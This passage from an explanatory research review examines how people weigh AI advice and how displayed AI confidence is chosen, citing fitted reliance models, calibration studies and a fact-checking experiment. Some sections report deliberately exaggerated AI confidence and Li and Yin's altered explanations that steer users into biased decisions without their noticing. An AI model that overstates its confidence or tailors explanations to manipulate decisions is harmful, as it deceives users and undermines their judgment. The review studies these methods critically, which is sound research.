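This AI weight is a share of the distance to the threshold, so it isn't comparable with the AI weight in the log-odds model. For all participants together, the fitted threshold for "over" was 68% and the AI weight was 0.41. The fitted log-odds model had an own weight of 0.78, an AI weight of 0.51 and a slight lean towards "over". The table shows what each model predicts after the AI says "over", alongside the prediction for a Bayesian who knows the AI's accuracy and treats its advice as independent.

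| Initial belief in "over 21" | Bayesian | Fitted log-odds model | Fitted threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% | 66% | 57% |
| 75% | 89% | 82% | 75% |
| 97.5% | 99% | 97% | 97.5% |

The threshold model's prediction is much closer to the observed 32% in the first row. The log-odds model still did worse when the researchers allowed for the possibility that people who reported near-certainty were less sure than they said.

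The average of 32% could combine very different responses, though. Perhaps most of these people stayed near 2.5% while about three in ten became nearly certain that the person was over 21. Some of those who changed their answers may have looked at the face again, or noticed that they had put the slider at the wrong end. The threshold model would then fit the average but not any individual's response.

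#### How much better the threshold model fits

Kovach and colleagues report a measure called completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a model captures. The log-odds model scored 42% and the threshold model 95%. Their prediction errors were much closer, with a typical error of 20 points for the log-odds model and 18 for the threshold model on answers left out of the fitting. Based on the published figures, a model that predicts nobody moves would have a typical error of about 21 points.

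These numbers are compatible because completeness counts only what a single rule could predict from the initial belief and the recommendation. The threshold model predicts nearly all of that, but most of the error comes from differences between people and occasions. Fitting each person separately reduced the typical error more, to about 16 points for the log-odds model and 13 for the threshold model. The threshold model was more accurate for 62% of participants, and the log-odds model was more accurate for the other 38%.

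In the personal fits, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher had an AI weight about 0.034 higher, compared with an average weight of 0.34. Those who rated their confidence in their own first answers ten points higher had a weight about 0.028 lower. Neither rating predicted the threshold. This suggests that people who trust the AI more move further towards the claim they read, rather than reading a stronger claim into "more likely".

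Participants gave these ratings after the experiment, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. Some participants were randomly assigned to see information about the AI's accuracy, but this hardly changed how accurate people thought it was overall (68% with the information and 67% without). Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether changing that belief would change the weight people give the AI's advice.

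### Explaining why people don't move

The threshold model explains some of the unchanged answers, since it predicts no movement when the AI confirms the person's answer. Kovach and colleagues argue that it can account for the full 78.6%. They calculate that, given how accurate people and the AI were, a 50% threshold is consistent with 56% to 85% of answers staying unchanged.

Their own data narrow that range. People and the AI were on the same side of 50% in 62.5% of cases, so the model with a 50% threshold predicts that about 62.5% of answers won't change, or somewhat more if some people give the AI no weight. People and the AI disagreed in the other 37.5% of cases, but only 21.4% of all answers changed, so people must have kept their answers in at least two fifths of the disagreements. A small group who always ignored the AI can't explain this, because only 8.5% of participants never changed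 an answer. Most people seem to respond to some disagreements and not to others, which is the pattern an activation stage is meant to model.

An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the person's belief stayed the same. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) make this point in *The Belief Update Gate*, a new analysis of their delegation experiment. People's ratings of the AI's accuracy had moved only about half as far as a Bayesian's would. The ratings that changed moved about 95% as far as the Bayesian benchmark, but 67.3% of ratings didn't change at all. Some people who left their rating unchanged may have held the same belief as before, while others may have changed their belief too little to bother adjusting the slider, rounded their answer or grown tired.

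The 95% figure leaves out every unchanged rating. This removes the weakest responses and makes the remaining ones look stronger, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure is not evidence that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. An integration stage fitted only to people who moved has the same problem. Its predictions are useful for those people, but it would overestimate the effect of advice on everyone else.

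### What each model can represent

| | Activation-integration | Weighted log-odds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | Yes, with a separate probability | Only with an own weight of 1 and an AI weight of 0 | Yes, when the advice confirms the person's view |
| Moving beyond the advice | Yes | Yes | Not beyond the threshold |
| Different responses to agreement and disagreement | Yes, learned from data | Same weights for both | Yes, built in |
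| Displayed confidence as an input | Yes | Yes | No |

Moving beyond the advice is often correct. For example, a person who is 80% sure of A should become 88% sure after an AI shows 65% for A. The log-odds model predicts this when both weights are 1. Kovach and colleagues note that if an AI states an exact probability, their kind of model becomes a fixed weighted average of the person's and the AI's probabilities. With an AI weight of 0.41, the person in this example would fall to 74%, even though the AI agreed with them. The threshold model may suit bare recommendations, but if it is extended to displayed percentages, it can also predict that agreement lowers confidence, like other averaging models.

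The log-odds model handles agreement better but uses the same weights whether the AI agrees or not. A researcher could fit a separate AI weight for each case. If people give agreement full weight but disagreement only half, the AI weight would be 1 for agreement and 0.5 for disagreement. This adds one parameter, but the model still can't predict a large group of people who don't move.

The activation-integration model can represent all of these responses, but fitting it takes thousands of answers. It is also harder to interpret than a single AI weight such as 0.5, because understanding a network with 600 parameters requires testing it case by case. The model predicts only one size of change for people who move in a given situation. If half of them adopt the AI's figure and half make a small adjustment, it predicts a change in between that few of them make.

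A compromise would keep the activation stage and replace the second network with weighted log-odds. This model would account for people who don't move, its use of displayed confidence would be easy to check, and it would have far fewer parameters to estimate. Researchers would still have to test whether it predicts as well as the networks, particularly near the ends of the scale, where the log-odds model did worst on the photographs.

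## Choosing the displayed confidence with a fitted model

If a model predicts how people respond to each possible display, a designer can use it to search for the display that leads to the best final answers. The result is a *display policy*, a rule that maps the AI's internal probability to what people see. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this with their activation-integration model and found that exaggerating the AI's confidence improved people's answers. But the AI was more accurate than unaided people on all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have helped.

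### How the method picks a curve

The researchers first fitted the reliance model to people's responses to roughly calibrated advice, then froze it. They changed only the display, using a curve with two adjustable numbers:

displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

The log-odds are for the answer the AI recommends, so they are never negative. α and β can't be negative either, so the curve can change the displayed confidence but not the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the AI's own probability. With α = 1 and β = 1, they see 83% when the AI's probability is 65% and 96% when it is 90%. They never see less than 73% with these settings.

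If someone gives the AI's log-odds half their proper weight, setting α = 2 exactly corrects for this. A larger β helps when someone ignores advice unless it looks fairly confident, because it raises the lowest confidence the display can show.

The method chooses the α and β that minimise the model's predicted loss:

predicted loss = P(no movement) × loss of initial answer + P(movement) × loss of predicted final answer

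The loss of an answer is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the person gives to the correct option. The loss is 0.22 if *p* is 80% and 1.61 if *p* is 20%.

Suppose a person is 80% sure of A and the AI recommends B. The model's predictions in this table are invented.

| | Display shows 65% | Display shows 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person moves | 50% | 65% |
| Belief in B if they move | 35% | 55% |
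| Average loss if B is correct | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Average loss if A is correct | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Showing the higher figure reduces the loss by 0.38 when the AI is right and increases it by 0.27 when the AI is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss if the AI is right in more than about 42% of such disagreements. The best curve depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with these particular people, as well as on how they respond to confidence.

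The reliance model uses people's age, education and other traits, but the finished curve takes only the AI's probability as input, so everyone sees the same displayed confidence for the same recommendation.

The paper plots the fitted curve but does not give the values of α and β. It describes β as large, which makes the displayed confidence jump as soon as the AI leans towards either answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice is of little use to people until its confidence reaches a certain level.

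### Simulations and experiments

The researchers first used the frozen model to simulate people's responses. They also made the AI more accurate by shifting its advice towards the correct answers, or less accurate by adding noise, and fitted a new curve for each version. The table compares the fitted curve with the original display.

| Accuracy of the AI's advice | Change in final accuracy | Change in share of answers that move |
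|---|---|---|
| 75% | +0.7 points | +8.3 points |
| 79% | +1.9 points | +9.1 points |
| 85% | +3.1 points | +11.1 points |

These gains are weak evidence that the curve works, because they were calculated with the same model used to select it. The original display was one of the options, so the search could hardly have ended with a curve that scored worse under the model. If the model mispredicts how people respond to high confidence, the simulation contains the same error.

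The experiments with people are a better test. The researchers recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person either the original or the modified display. Accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI's news article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points and gives the example of a 70% probability displayed as 80%.

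The researchers then tested the American curve on people in the United Kingdom, with 50 participants per task. The modified display raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on dating paintings and 1.7 points on recognising cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the American and British data combined (p = 0.009).

The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. It predicted that the share of answers that moved would rise by about 9 percentage points, but the share rose by 3.3 points in the United States and 14.3 in the United Kingdom.

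The test used new participants but the same tasks. Each task is a fixed set of 32 questions, so the curve already suited the AI's record on the questions in the test. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, too few to fit individual questions. But the experiments don't show whether it would work with an AI whose confidence and accuracy are related differently.

### Pushing people towards a more accurate AI

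The table shows accuracy in the data that the researchers used to fit the model. The values in the last column are calculated, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent.

| Task | People alone | People with the original display | AI alone | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Recognising a city | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 74% |
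| Detecting sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Predicting income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 60% |

People were less accurate than the AI on every task, even with its advice. On paintings, ten extra switches to the AI's answer would produce about seven more correct answers, even if people switched at random, compared with only one or two on sarcasm. This fits the results, since the gains were larger for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks. The British test used only paintings and cities, where the AI had its largest lead.

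If people had been right 85% of the time and the AI 78%, the AI would have been right in only 38% of disagreements, and switching to its answer in ten more of them, chosen at random, would have produced about two fewer correct answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI was more accurate than people on average, and say researchers need to find out when calibrated advice is better.

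Other experiments suggest that exaggerating confidence can be counterproductive when the AI's lead is small. In the city experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, where the AI led by only about five points, an overconfident display produced a smaller gain than a calibrated one. In Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles, high confidence made wrong advice much more harmful.

#### A constant figure did about as well

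An experiment in the paper's appendix provides the best evidence on whether the shape of the curve mattered. The researchers gave 100 people the painting task with one of four displays. Two of the displays showed the same confidence for every recommendation, so they gave no information about which recommendations to trust.

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
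|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted curve | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain corrects for differences between the groups' initial answers. The researchers sorted the answers into 21 bins by initial slider position and averaged the gain across the bins. Rare starting positions therefore count as much as common ones, which is why the adjusted gains are larger than the simple differences.

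Always showing 97.5% confidence achieved the same adjusted gain in accuracy as the fitted curve. Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the curve because it made people change their answers most often, but changing an answer is useful only if it makes the answer better. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from pushing people towards a better source.

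The display that always showed 75% also beat the original, although it understated an AI that was right on 90% of the paintings. The original display may have understated the AI even more, so some of the gain on paintings may have come from better calibration. The researchers checked calibration across all four tasks together, so the AI could have been underconfident on paintings and overconfident elsewhere. Its advice was also an average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging pulls confidence towards the middle when those answers disagree.

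No curve of this kind can make the AI's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the curve never gives a more probable recommendation a lower displayed figure. This separation can matter more than accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a case in which a less accurate AI leads to better joint decisions than a more accurate one because its confidence separates right and wrong answers more clearly.

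### Confidence, payment and feedback

The researchers also counted higher confidence in the correct answer as a success. They scored each answer from −1 (certain of the wrong option) to 1 (certain of the right one) and averaged the scores. The modified display raised this average by 0.15 in the British test.

The average score can rise even if people's judgment gets worse. Someone who is right on 80% of questions and always reports 80% confidence averages 0.36. If they always report 100% instead, their average rises to 0.60, although they are no more accurate and are now badly overconfident. A rise of 0.15 could therefore reflect better judgment, worse calibration, or some of each. The loss used to fit the curve doesn't have this problem, because it heavily penalises certainty in a wrong answer. Reporting the same loss for the participants' actual answers would show whether their probabilities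 improved.

The payments may also have affected the results. The bonus formula applied the same kind of score only to the answer people gave before the advice, so they earned nothing extra by using the advice well. The formula also encouraged them to exaggerate their self-confidence, since anyone who is even 60% sure maximises their expected score by claiming certainty. The reliance model uses these initial answers to measure self-confidence.

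Participants got no feedback on whether the AI was right, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested what happens when people do get feedback. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants briefly saw moving dots, then read an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

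| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials, and ended up judging it as well as other participants judged the standard AI. A display that relies on exaggerated confidence may therefore lose its effect once users see enough outcomes. The experiment made learning unusually easy, since feedback was immediate and a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Many real users learn the outcome months later or never, so they might respond to the exaggeration for much longer.

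Li and Steyvers model people's beliefs with a formula much like the display curve:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × displayed log-odds

People update *b* and *w* after each outcome, in proportion to how surprising it was. At the start, the average values were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, so a typical person already overestimated the AI at low confidence, thinking it was right about 65% of the time when it displayed 50%, and 74% when it displayed 65%. A display with α = 1 and β = 1 would show 83% instead of 65%, which would raise that person's estimate from 74% to 85%. The task didn't involve people's own opinions, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that people underweight advice. It does suggest that misreading the displayed figure isn't always the cause of underweighting. When it isn't, showing a larger figure would offset the underweighting without addressing its cause.

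### When a miscalibrated display helps in theory

Vodrahalli and colleagues also use a simpler model to work out when exaggerating or understating the AI's confidence helps. In this model, the person adopts the AI's answer and displayed confidence if that confidence is higher than their own, and otherwise keeps their answer. The designer knows how calibrated the person and the AI are and wants to minimise the loss on the final answer.

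If the person is overconfident, the display should sometimes overstate the AI's confidence. Suppose the person reports 80% confidence in A but is right only 64% of the time, and the AI recommends B with a true probability of 70%. The AI is more likely to be right, but the person will follow it only if the display shows more than 80%.

If the person is underconfident, the display should sometimes understate the AI's confidence. Suppose they report 80% confidence but are right 96% of the time, and the AI recommends the other answer with a true probability of 85%. Displaying 85% would persuade them to switch to the answer less likely to be right, and displaying less than 80% would prevent this.

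A third case is someone who is calibrated but follows the AI only if it looks at least 10 points more confident than they are. If this person is 65% sure and the AI's true probability is 70%, the display has to show 75% to persuade them. The exaggeration leaves them slightly too confident, but ignoring the AI would be worse. If they are 52% sure and the AI's probability is 54%, the display would have to show 62%, and the loss from exaggerating would outweigh the tiny benefit of following the AI, so the designer should show the true figure.

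In all these cases, the best display changes the displayed confidence only enough to produce the better choice. The designer needs to know the person's initial answer, their reported confidence and how accurate people with that confidence are. The AI's probabilities must also be calibrated first. The curve in the experiments did not use any of this information about the person. It raised the displayed confidence for underconfident and overconfident people alike, so it could correct the first and third mistakes only on average and could make the second worse.

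According to Stanford HAI, the researchers think exaggerated confidence could suit only systems that advise people, and that AI acting largely on its own still needs calibrated confidence. Zou, the senior author, accepts that an overconfident AI could talk people into mistakes, but argues that a calibrated AI can't prevent mistakes if people ignore its advice.

### Adjusting the display to the person's confidence

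A calibrated display can help less than expected even when people don't underweight the AI's advice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) starts from the observation that a sensible person becomes readier to choose an answer as either their own confidence in it or the AI's rises. This works only if the answer is more likely to be right when both are more confident. Calibration alone does not guarantee this condition, which the paper calls *human alignment*.

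Suppose a person draws a card from each of 200 piles, and each time an AI says there is a 60% chance that the card is red. In 100 cases the person also thinks red is likely, and 50 of those cards are red. In the other 100 the person thinks red is unlikely, and 70 are red. The AI is calibrated, because 120 of the 200 cards, or 60%, are red. But a person who sees 60% every time and trusts their own impression will choose red more readily in the cases where red is less likely.

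Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks and found violations of human alignment for paintings, sarcasm and income. People might therefore have done badly with the calibrated display on those three tasks even if they had given the AI a sensible weight.

Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the display would show 50% to people who think red is likely and 70% to people who think it is unlikely. Both figures are true, so the display doesn't rely on exaggeration. But the system has to ask for the person's confidence before it shows its own.

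Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, with 703 people playing a card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a randomly drawn card, saw the AI's probability and could then change their guess. The AI was calibrated in the three groups that saw its original probabilities, but they varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people tended to see too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, and too many red ones when it was blacker.

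Participants who first guessed the less likely colour corrected themselves at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups. Recalibrating the AI for people who saw the misleading cards produced an improvement of only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when people's first guess was already the better one, but weak when they needed correcting.

The researchers expect larger gains from finer categories or more data. The new figure already takes people's own confidence into account, so they should use it unchanged. They may instead combine it with their own view, which would count that view twice.

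Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, also use misalignment to explain why better-calibrated displays have not reliably improved decisions. They cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated confidences can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse of the two sources. Alignment may also help people learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a decision-maker can more efficiently learn the best way to use an AI's advice when their confidence and the AI's are perfectly aligned.

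### Undoing a standard distortion

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted an AI's displayed confidence using prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. They applied the approximate inverse of a standard formula for this distortion to the AI's calibrated probabilities. They used a value for the formula estimated for Americans in an international survey, rather than fitting a model to their own users.

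Their formula turns 10% into about 5%, 30% into 26%, 65% into 78% and 90% into 99.8%. The approximation overshoots near the top, where an exact inverse would turn 90% into 97%. Unlike a curve with a large β, the formula lowers small probabilities as well as raising large ones.

Two experiments tested five displays. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then could revise their rating after seeing the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. People's decisions followed the predictions most closely with the corrected, calibrated display, while calibration alone made almost no difference. Reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between displays, except that it was lowest for a control version with random outcomes.

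A higher correlation doesn't prove that people decided better. The correction spreads the displayed figures further apart, which can by itself raise the correlation if people's ratings contain a fixed amount of random variation. The control version used similar figures and produced a lower correlation, but participants saw the outcome of every case, so the correlation may have been lower because they learned that the control's predictions were worthless. Comparing people's loan decisions with actual repayments would show whether the corrected display led to better lending.

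### Estimating who is more likely to be right

A designer can also tell people whether to trust themselves or the AI on a particular case. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) points out that low AI confidence is a poor reason to doubt the AI if the person is even less likely to be right. If the AI has a 65% chance of being right on a case, a person with a 55% chance should trust it, but a person with an 80% chance should not.

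People's own confidence is an unreliable guide to these chances, so Ma and colleagues estimate them from behaviour. For a task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the method has four steps:

1. The person makes predictions for a small sample of cases.
2. The system fits a set of simple rules that reproduce those predictions.
3. The person corrects any rules that don't match how they think.
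4. For each new case, the system finds similar past cases with known answers, applies the person's rules to them and calculates how often the rules are right, giving closer cases more weight.

The researchers tried three ways of using the estimate. One displays the person's and the AI's chances of being right, another changes the workflow, and the third changes the recommendation. The last two use people's tendency to anchor on the AI's advice when the AI is more likely to be right, and encourage independent thought when the person is.

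In an experiment with 293 people, all three led to more appropriate trust than the baseline conditions, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved final decisions. A curve that exaggerates every recommendation can't be expected to help when the AI is wrong.

The method is less reliable when a person knows something unusual about a case that the system can't observe, because their record on similar cases then underestimates their accuracy on this one. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a related limit for systems that assign each case to either the person or the AI. Such a system needs detailed estimates of where each is better, which are impossible to get when people rely on information hidden from it.

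### Deciding whether to give advice at all

*The Value of AI Advice* uses a reliance model to decide when an AI should withhold advice. The paper argues that even rejected advice takes up an expert's time, because the expert has to work out why the AI disagrees. Its system gives advice only if the expected benefit outweighs the time lost.

Suppose a wrong final decision on a two-way question costs 1, and dealing with a contradiction costs *c*. If the AI's answer is right with probability *q* and the expert accepts it with probability *p*, the system should contradict the expert when:

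p × (2q − 1) > c

The left side is the expected reduction in errors. With *c* = 0.1, the rule gives these results:

| Chance that the AI is right | Chance that the expert accepts | Expected reduction in errors | Give advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 0.09 | No |
| 85% | 10% | 0.07 | No |
| 85% | 60% | 0.42 | Yes |

In the second row, the AI has good advice but the expert will almost certainly reject it, so it is better for the AI to give no advice. A system that exaggerated its confidence would be designed to raise the 10% instead. This system displays its confidence honestly, as the share of past cases in which the rule behind the advice was right. It uses the reliance model in training, to learn advice that is accurate and convincing enough to be worth giving to a particular expert.

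In simulations with real data sets, these advisors added more value than advisors trained only for accuracy, which sometimes left experts worse off than working alone. The experts were also simulated, and followed an assumed pattern of accepting advice.

The system also estimates *q* from the facts of the case without using the expert's own answer. If an expert is 80% sure of A and an independent, calibrated AI is 85% sure of B, the probability of B is 59%. The expected reduction in errors at 60% acceptance is then about 0.10 rather than 0.42, barely enough to justify interrupting the expert. The system would interrupt good experts too often unless it adjusted for how accurate they are.

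### The same method with other goals

Designers choose what the method optimises, so they can use it to steer people's decisions as well as to improve them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, demonstrated this with explanations, the scores that show how much each fact contributed to an AI's recommendation. They trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision while still appearing to support the AI's recommendation.

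The altered explanations significantly improved decisions on most tasks when they were designed to help. They made decisions significantly less fair when they were designed to create bias, for example by leading people to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women. People generally noticed nothing wrong with them. Li and Yin needed only the AI's output and a record of how people had responded, not access to the AI itself.

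A company could use the same method to fit a confidence curve that maximises sales or acceptance instead of accuracy. A user who sees 83% can't tell whether the AI's own probability was 83% or 65%. Finding out would require comparing many displayed figures with what happened.

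## Choosing what to disclose from measured accuracy

A designer can also choose a display without modelling how people weigh an AI's advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. For example, if people correctly judge 82% of the statements that an AI gives a 90% chance of being true, V(0.9) is 0.82. The designer doesn't need to know whether they reached those judgments by averaging, adding log-odds or ignoring the AI.

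Here x is the probability of one fixed answer, such as "true", so it runs from 0 to 1. An x of 0.1 means the AI is 90% confident that the statement is false.

### How the curve picks a display

A display can omit information and still be calibrated. Suppose an AI gives half of a set of statements a 60% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. The designer can display these two figures or show their average, 75%, for every statement. The table compares the two displays for two hypothetical curves.

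| | V(0.6) | V(0.9) | Accuracy if people see 60% and 90% | V(0.75), the accuracy if everyone sees 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex curve | 66% | 82% | 74% | 72% |
| Curve that bends the other way | 66% | 82% | 74% | 77% |

With the convex curve, merging the groups loses 2 points. Merging would make no difference if V(0.75) were exactly 74%. A curve is *convex* if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below the curve, so the average of two values of V is at least as high as V at the average. If the whole curve is convex, merging never helps, and the designer should display every probability.

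A Bayesian whose information is independent of the AI's always has a convex curve, because extra detail can't make their decisions worse. The curve could be concave if people stopped checking statements when the displayed confidence was 90% but still checked them at 75%.

The curve also shows where people would do better to copy the AI. Someone who always copies it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is x when x is above 0.5 and 1 − x when it is below. At 90%, copying would be right 90% of the time, but the people in the example are right only 82% of the time, so they must be overruling the AI too often. At 60%, they are right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for copying, so their own knowledge helps.

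If the AI is allowed to decide some cases alone, the designer should let it decide the 90% cases and leave the 60% cases to people. Accuracy would then average 78%, compared with 74% if people decided everything.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 people in the United States. Each person judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They gave their own probability on a slider and learned the correct answer after each statement. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities also improved their chance of winning $20.

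People were right on 73.5% of statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%, but the two differed greatly at some displayed confidence levels. When the AI displayed 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it displayed less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI displayed 100% confidence than when it displayed 50%. This effect was too weak to change the curve's basic shape, which was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96).

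The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of different policies. In September 2024, they tested five policies on 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, knowing only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
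| People decide everything and see one of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest seeing only the average, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The most accurate policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. But a probability near 50% doesn't tell people much. Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its exact probability on the others added only 0.2 points of accuracy, which could easily be chance.

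Showing three averages worked as well as showing the full range of probabilities. The measured curve is close to three straight segments, and merging cases along a straight segment does not reduce accuracy. A designer who has to leave every decision to people could therefore use a very simple display on this task.

The researchers also checked whether a system should ask people for their own probabilities and combine them with the AI's. A statistical rule that did this reached 75.3% accuracy, barely better than the 74.9% of the best policy in the test. People's probabilities helped mainly on the statements that this policy left to them.

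Some predictions were easier than others. When the AI decided a case, the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy from its calibrated probability instead of observing it, and the AI decided more than half of the cases under the best policy. The 73.5% in the second row is the accuracy from the first stage. The display with three averages and the policy with no AI probabilities are better tests of the predictions.

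### Whether the curve stays the same

The method assumes that V stays the same when the display policy changes. People who see 57% must do equally well whether the AI's probability was 57% for every such statement or ranged from 40% to 68% and averaged 57%. The wording must not matter either.

The display with three averages provides good evidence on merging. The curve predicted that people would be right 73% of the time when they saw 24% and 79% when they saw 81%, and they were actually right 73% and 78% of the time. A designer who assumed that people would be right as often as they were on the same statements without the AI's probabilities would have predicted 61% and 74%.

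The largest error was for the policy with no AI probabilities, where people did 1.6 points better than predicted. The prediction used their accuracy on statements to which the AI gave a probability of about 65%. But under this policy, people also judged statements that were easy for the AI, which were probably a little easier for people too.

This error could be much larger in other settings. Suppose a person has the same information as the AI, and a displayed 50% is the average for statements that the AI rates 100% likely to be true and statements that it rates 0% likely. The person judges every statement correctly. If the AI instead rates every statement 50% likely, the person sees the same display but judges only half of the statements correctly.

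Amin and colleagues note that the assumption typically fails when the person's information and the AI's are not independent. In the fact-checking experiment, the two sources of information were weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The correlation could be much stronger when a person and an AI examine the same X-ray, so a designer would have to retest the predictions.

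Every display in both stages was a numerical probability, so the experiment provides no evidence on wording. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky call the display with three averages "Stoplight", but participants saw numbers rather than colours. A green light might affect people differently from a displayed 81%.

The assumption is therefore a useful approximation here, but a joint test rejects the hypothesis that all the first-stage predictions were exactly right (p = 0.010). Part of the mismatch may have a cause other than the assumption, since people in the second stage were 1.2 points less accurate than those in the first stage with the same full display.

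### Why people under-responded

The curve shows that people overruled the AI too often, but not whether they trusted it too little, which the researchers call *AI neglect*, or trusted themselves too much. The researchers used a separate analysis to tell the two apart:

1. They used the trials without AI probabilities to find out what people's own information was worth, by comparing people's ratings with the correct answers.
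2. They estimated what information people had in the trials with AI probabilities, allowing for the reduced effort.
3. They matched this information to people's final answers by rank. For any given AI probability, they assumed that people with stronger evidence for "true" gave higher answers.
4. They compared the resulting rule for combining the two sources with a Bayesian's.

In a simple log-odds version of this rule, people gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. The same kind of model gave weights of 0.87 and 0.26 in the 2023 version of the radiology study. The table applies both pairs of weights to a person whose own information gives A a probability of 80% when the AI displays 85% for B, assuming A and B start out equally likely. A Bayesian would give B a probability of 59%.

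| | Belief in B | Belief in B if the own weight were 1 | Belief in B if the AI weight were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers (1.6 and 0.8) | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Radiologists (0.87 and 0.26) | 32% | 28% | 63% |

The two groups end up with almost the same belief for different reasons. Correcting the fact-checkers' view of their own information helps them most, while the radiologists need to give the AI more weight.

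The researchers' more flexible estimates for the fact-checkers lead to the same conclusion. Removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points and removing AI neglect by 0.1, compared with 2.2 for fully Bayesian reasoning. People's answers in the first stage also suggest overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true, even though they received feedback after every statement.

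Learning how often they are wrong when they feel certain would probably help these people more than reassurance about the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different tasks and methods.

The analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone combines the information by the same rule, one that may describe few individuals well. It also assumes that the measures of effort, such as time spent and use of outside sources, capture every way that seeing the AI's probability changed what people found out for themselves.

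### What changes with a better AI

V describes people and the spread of x describes the AI, so a designer can keep the same curve and substitute a newer model's probabilities. The August 2026 version of the paper does this on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division of cases | Share of cases left to people |
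|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
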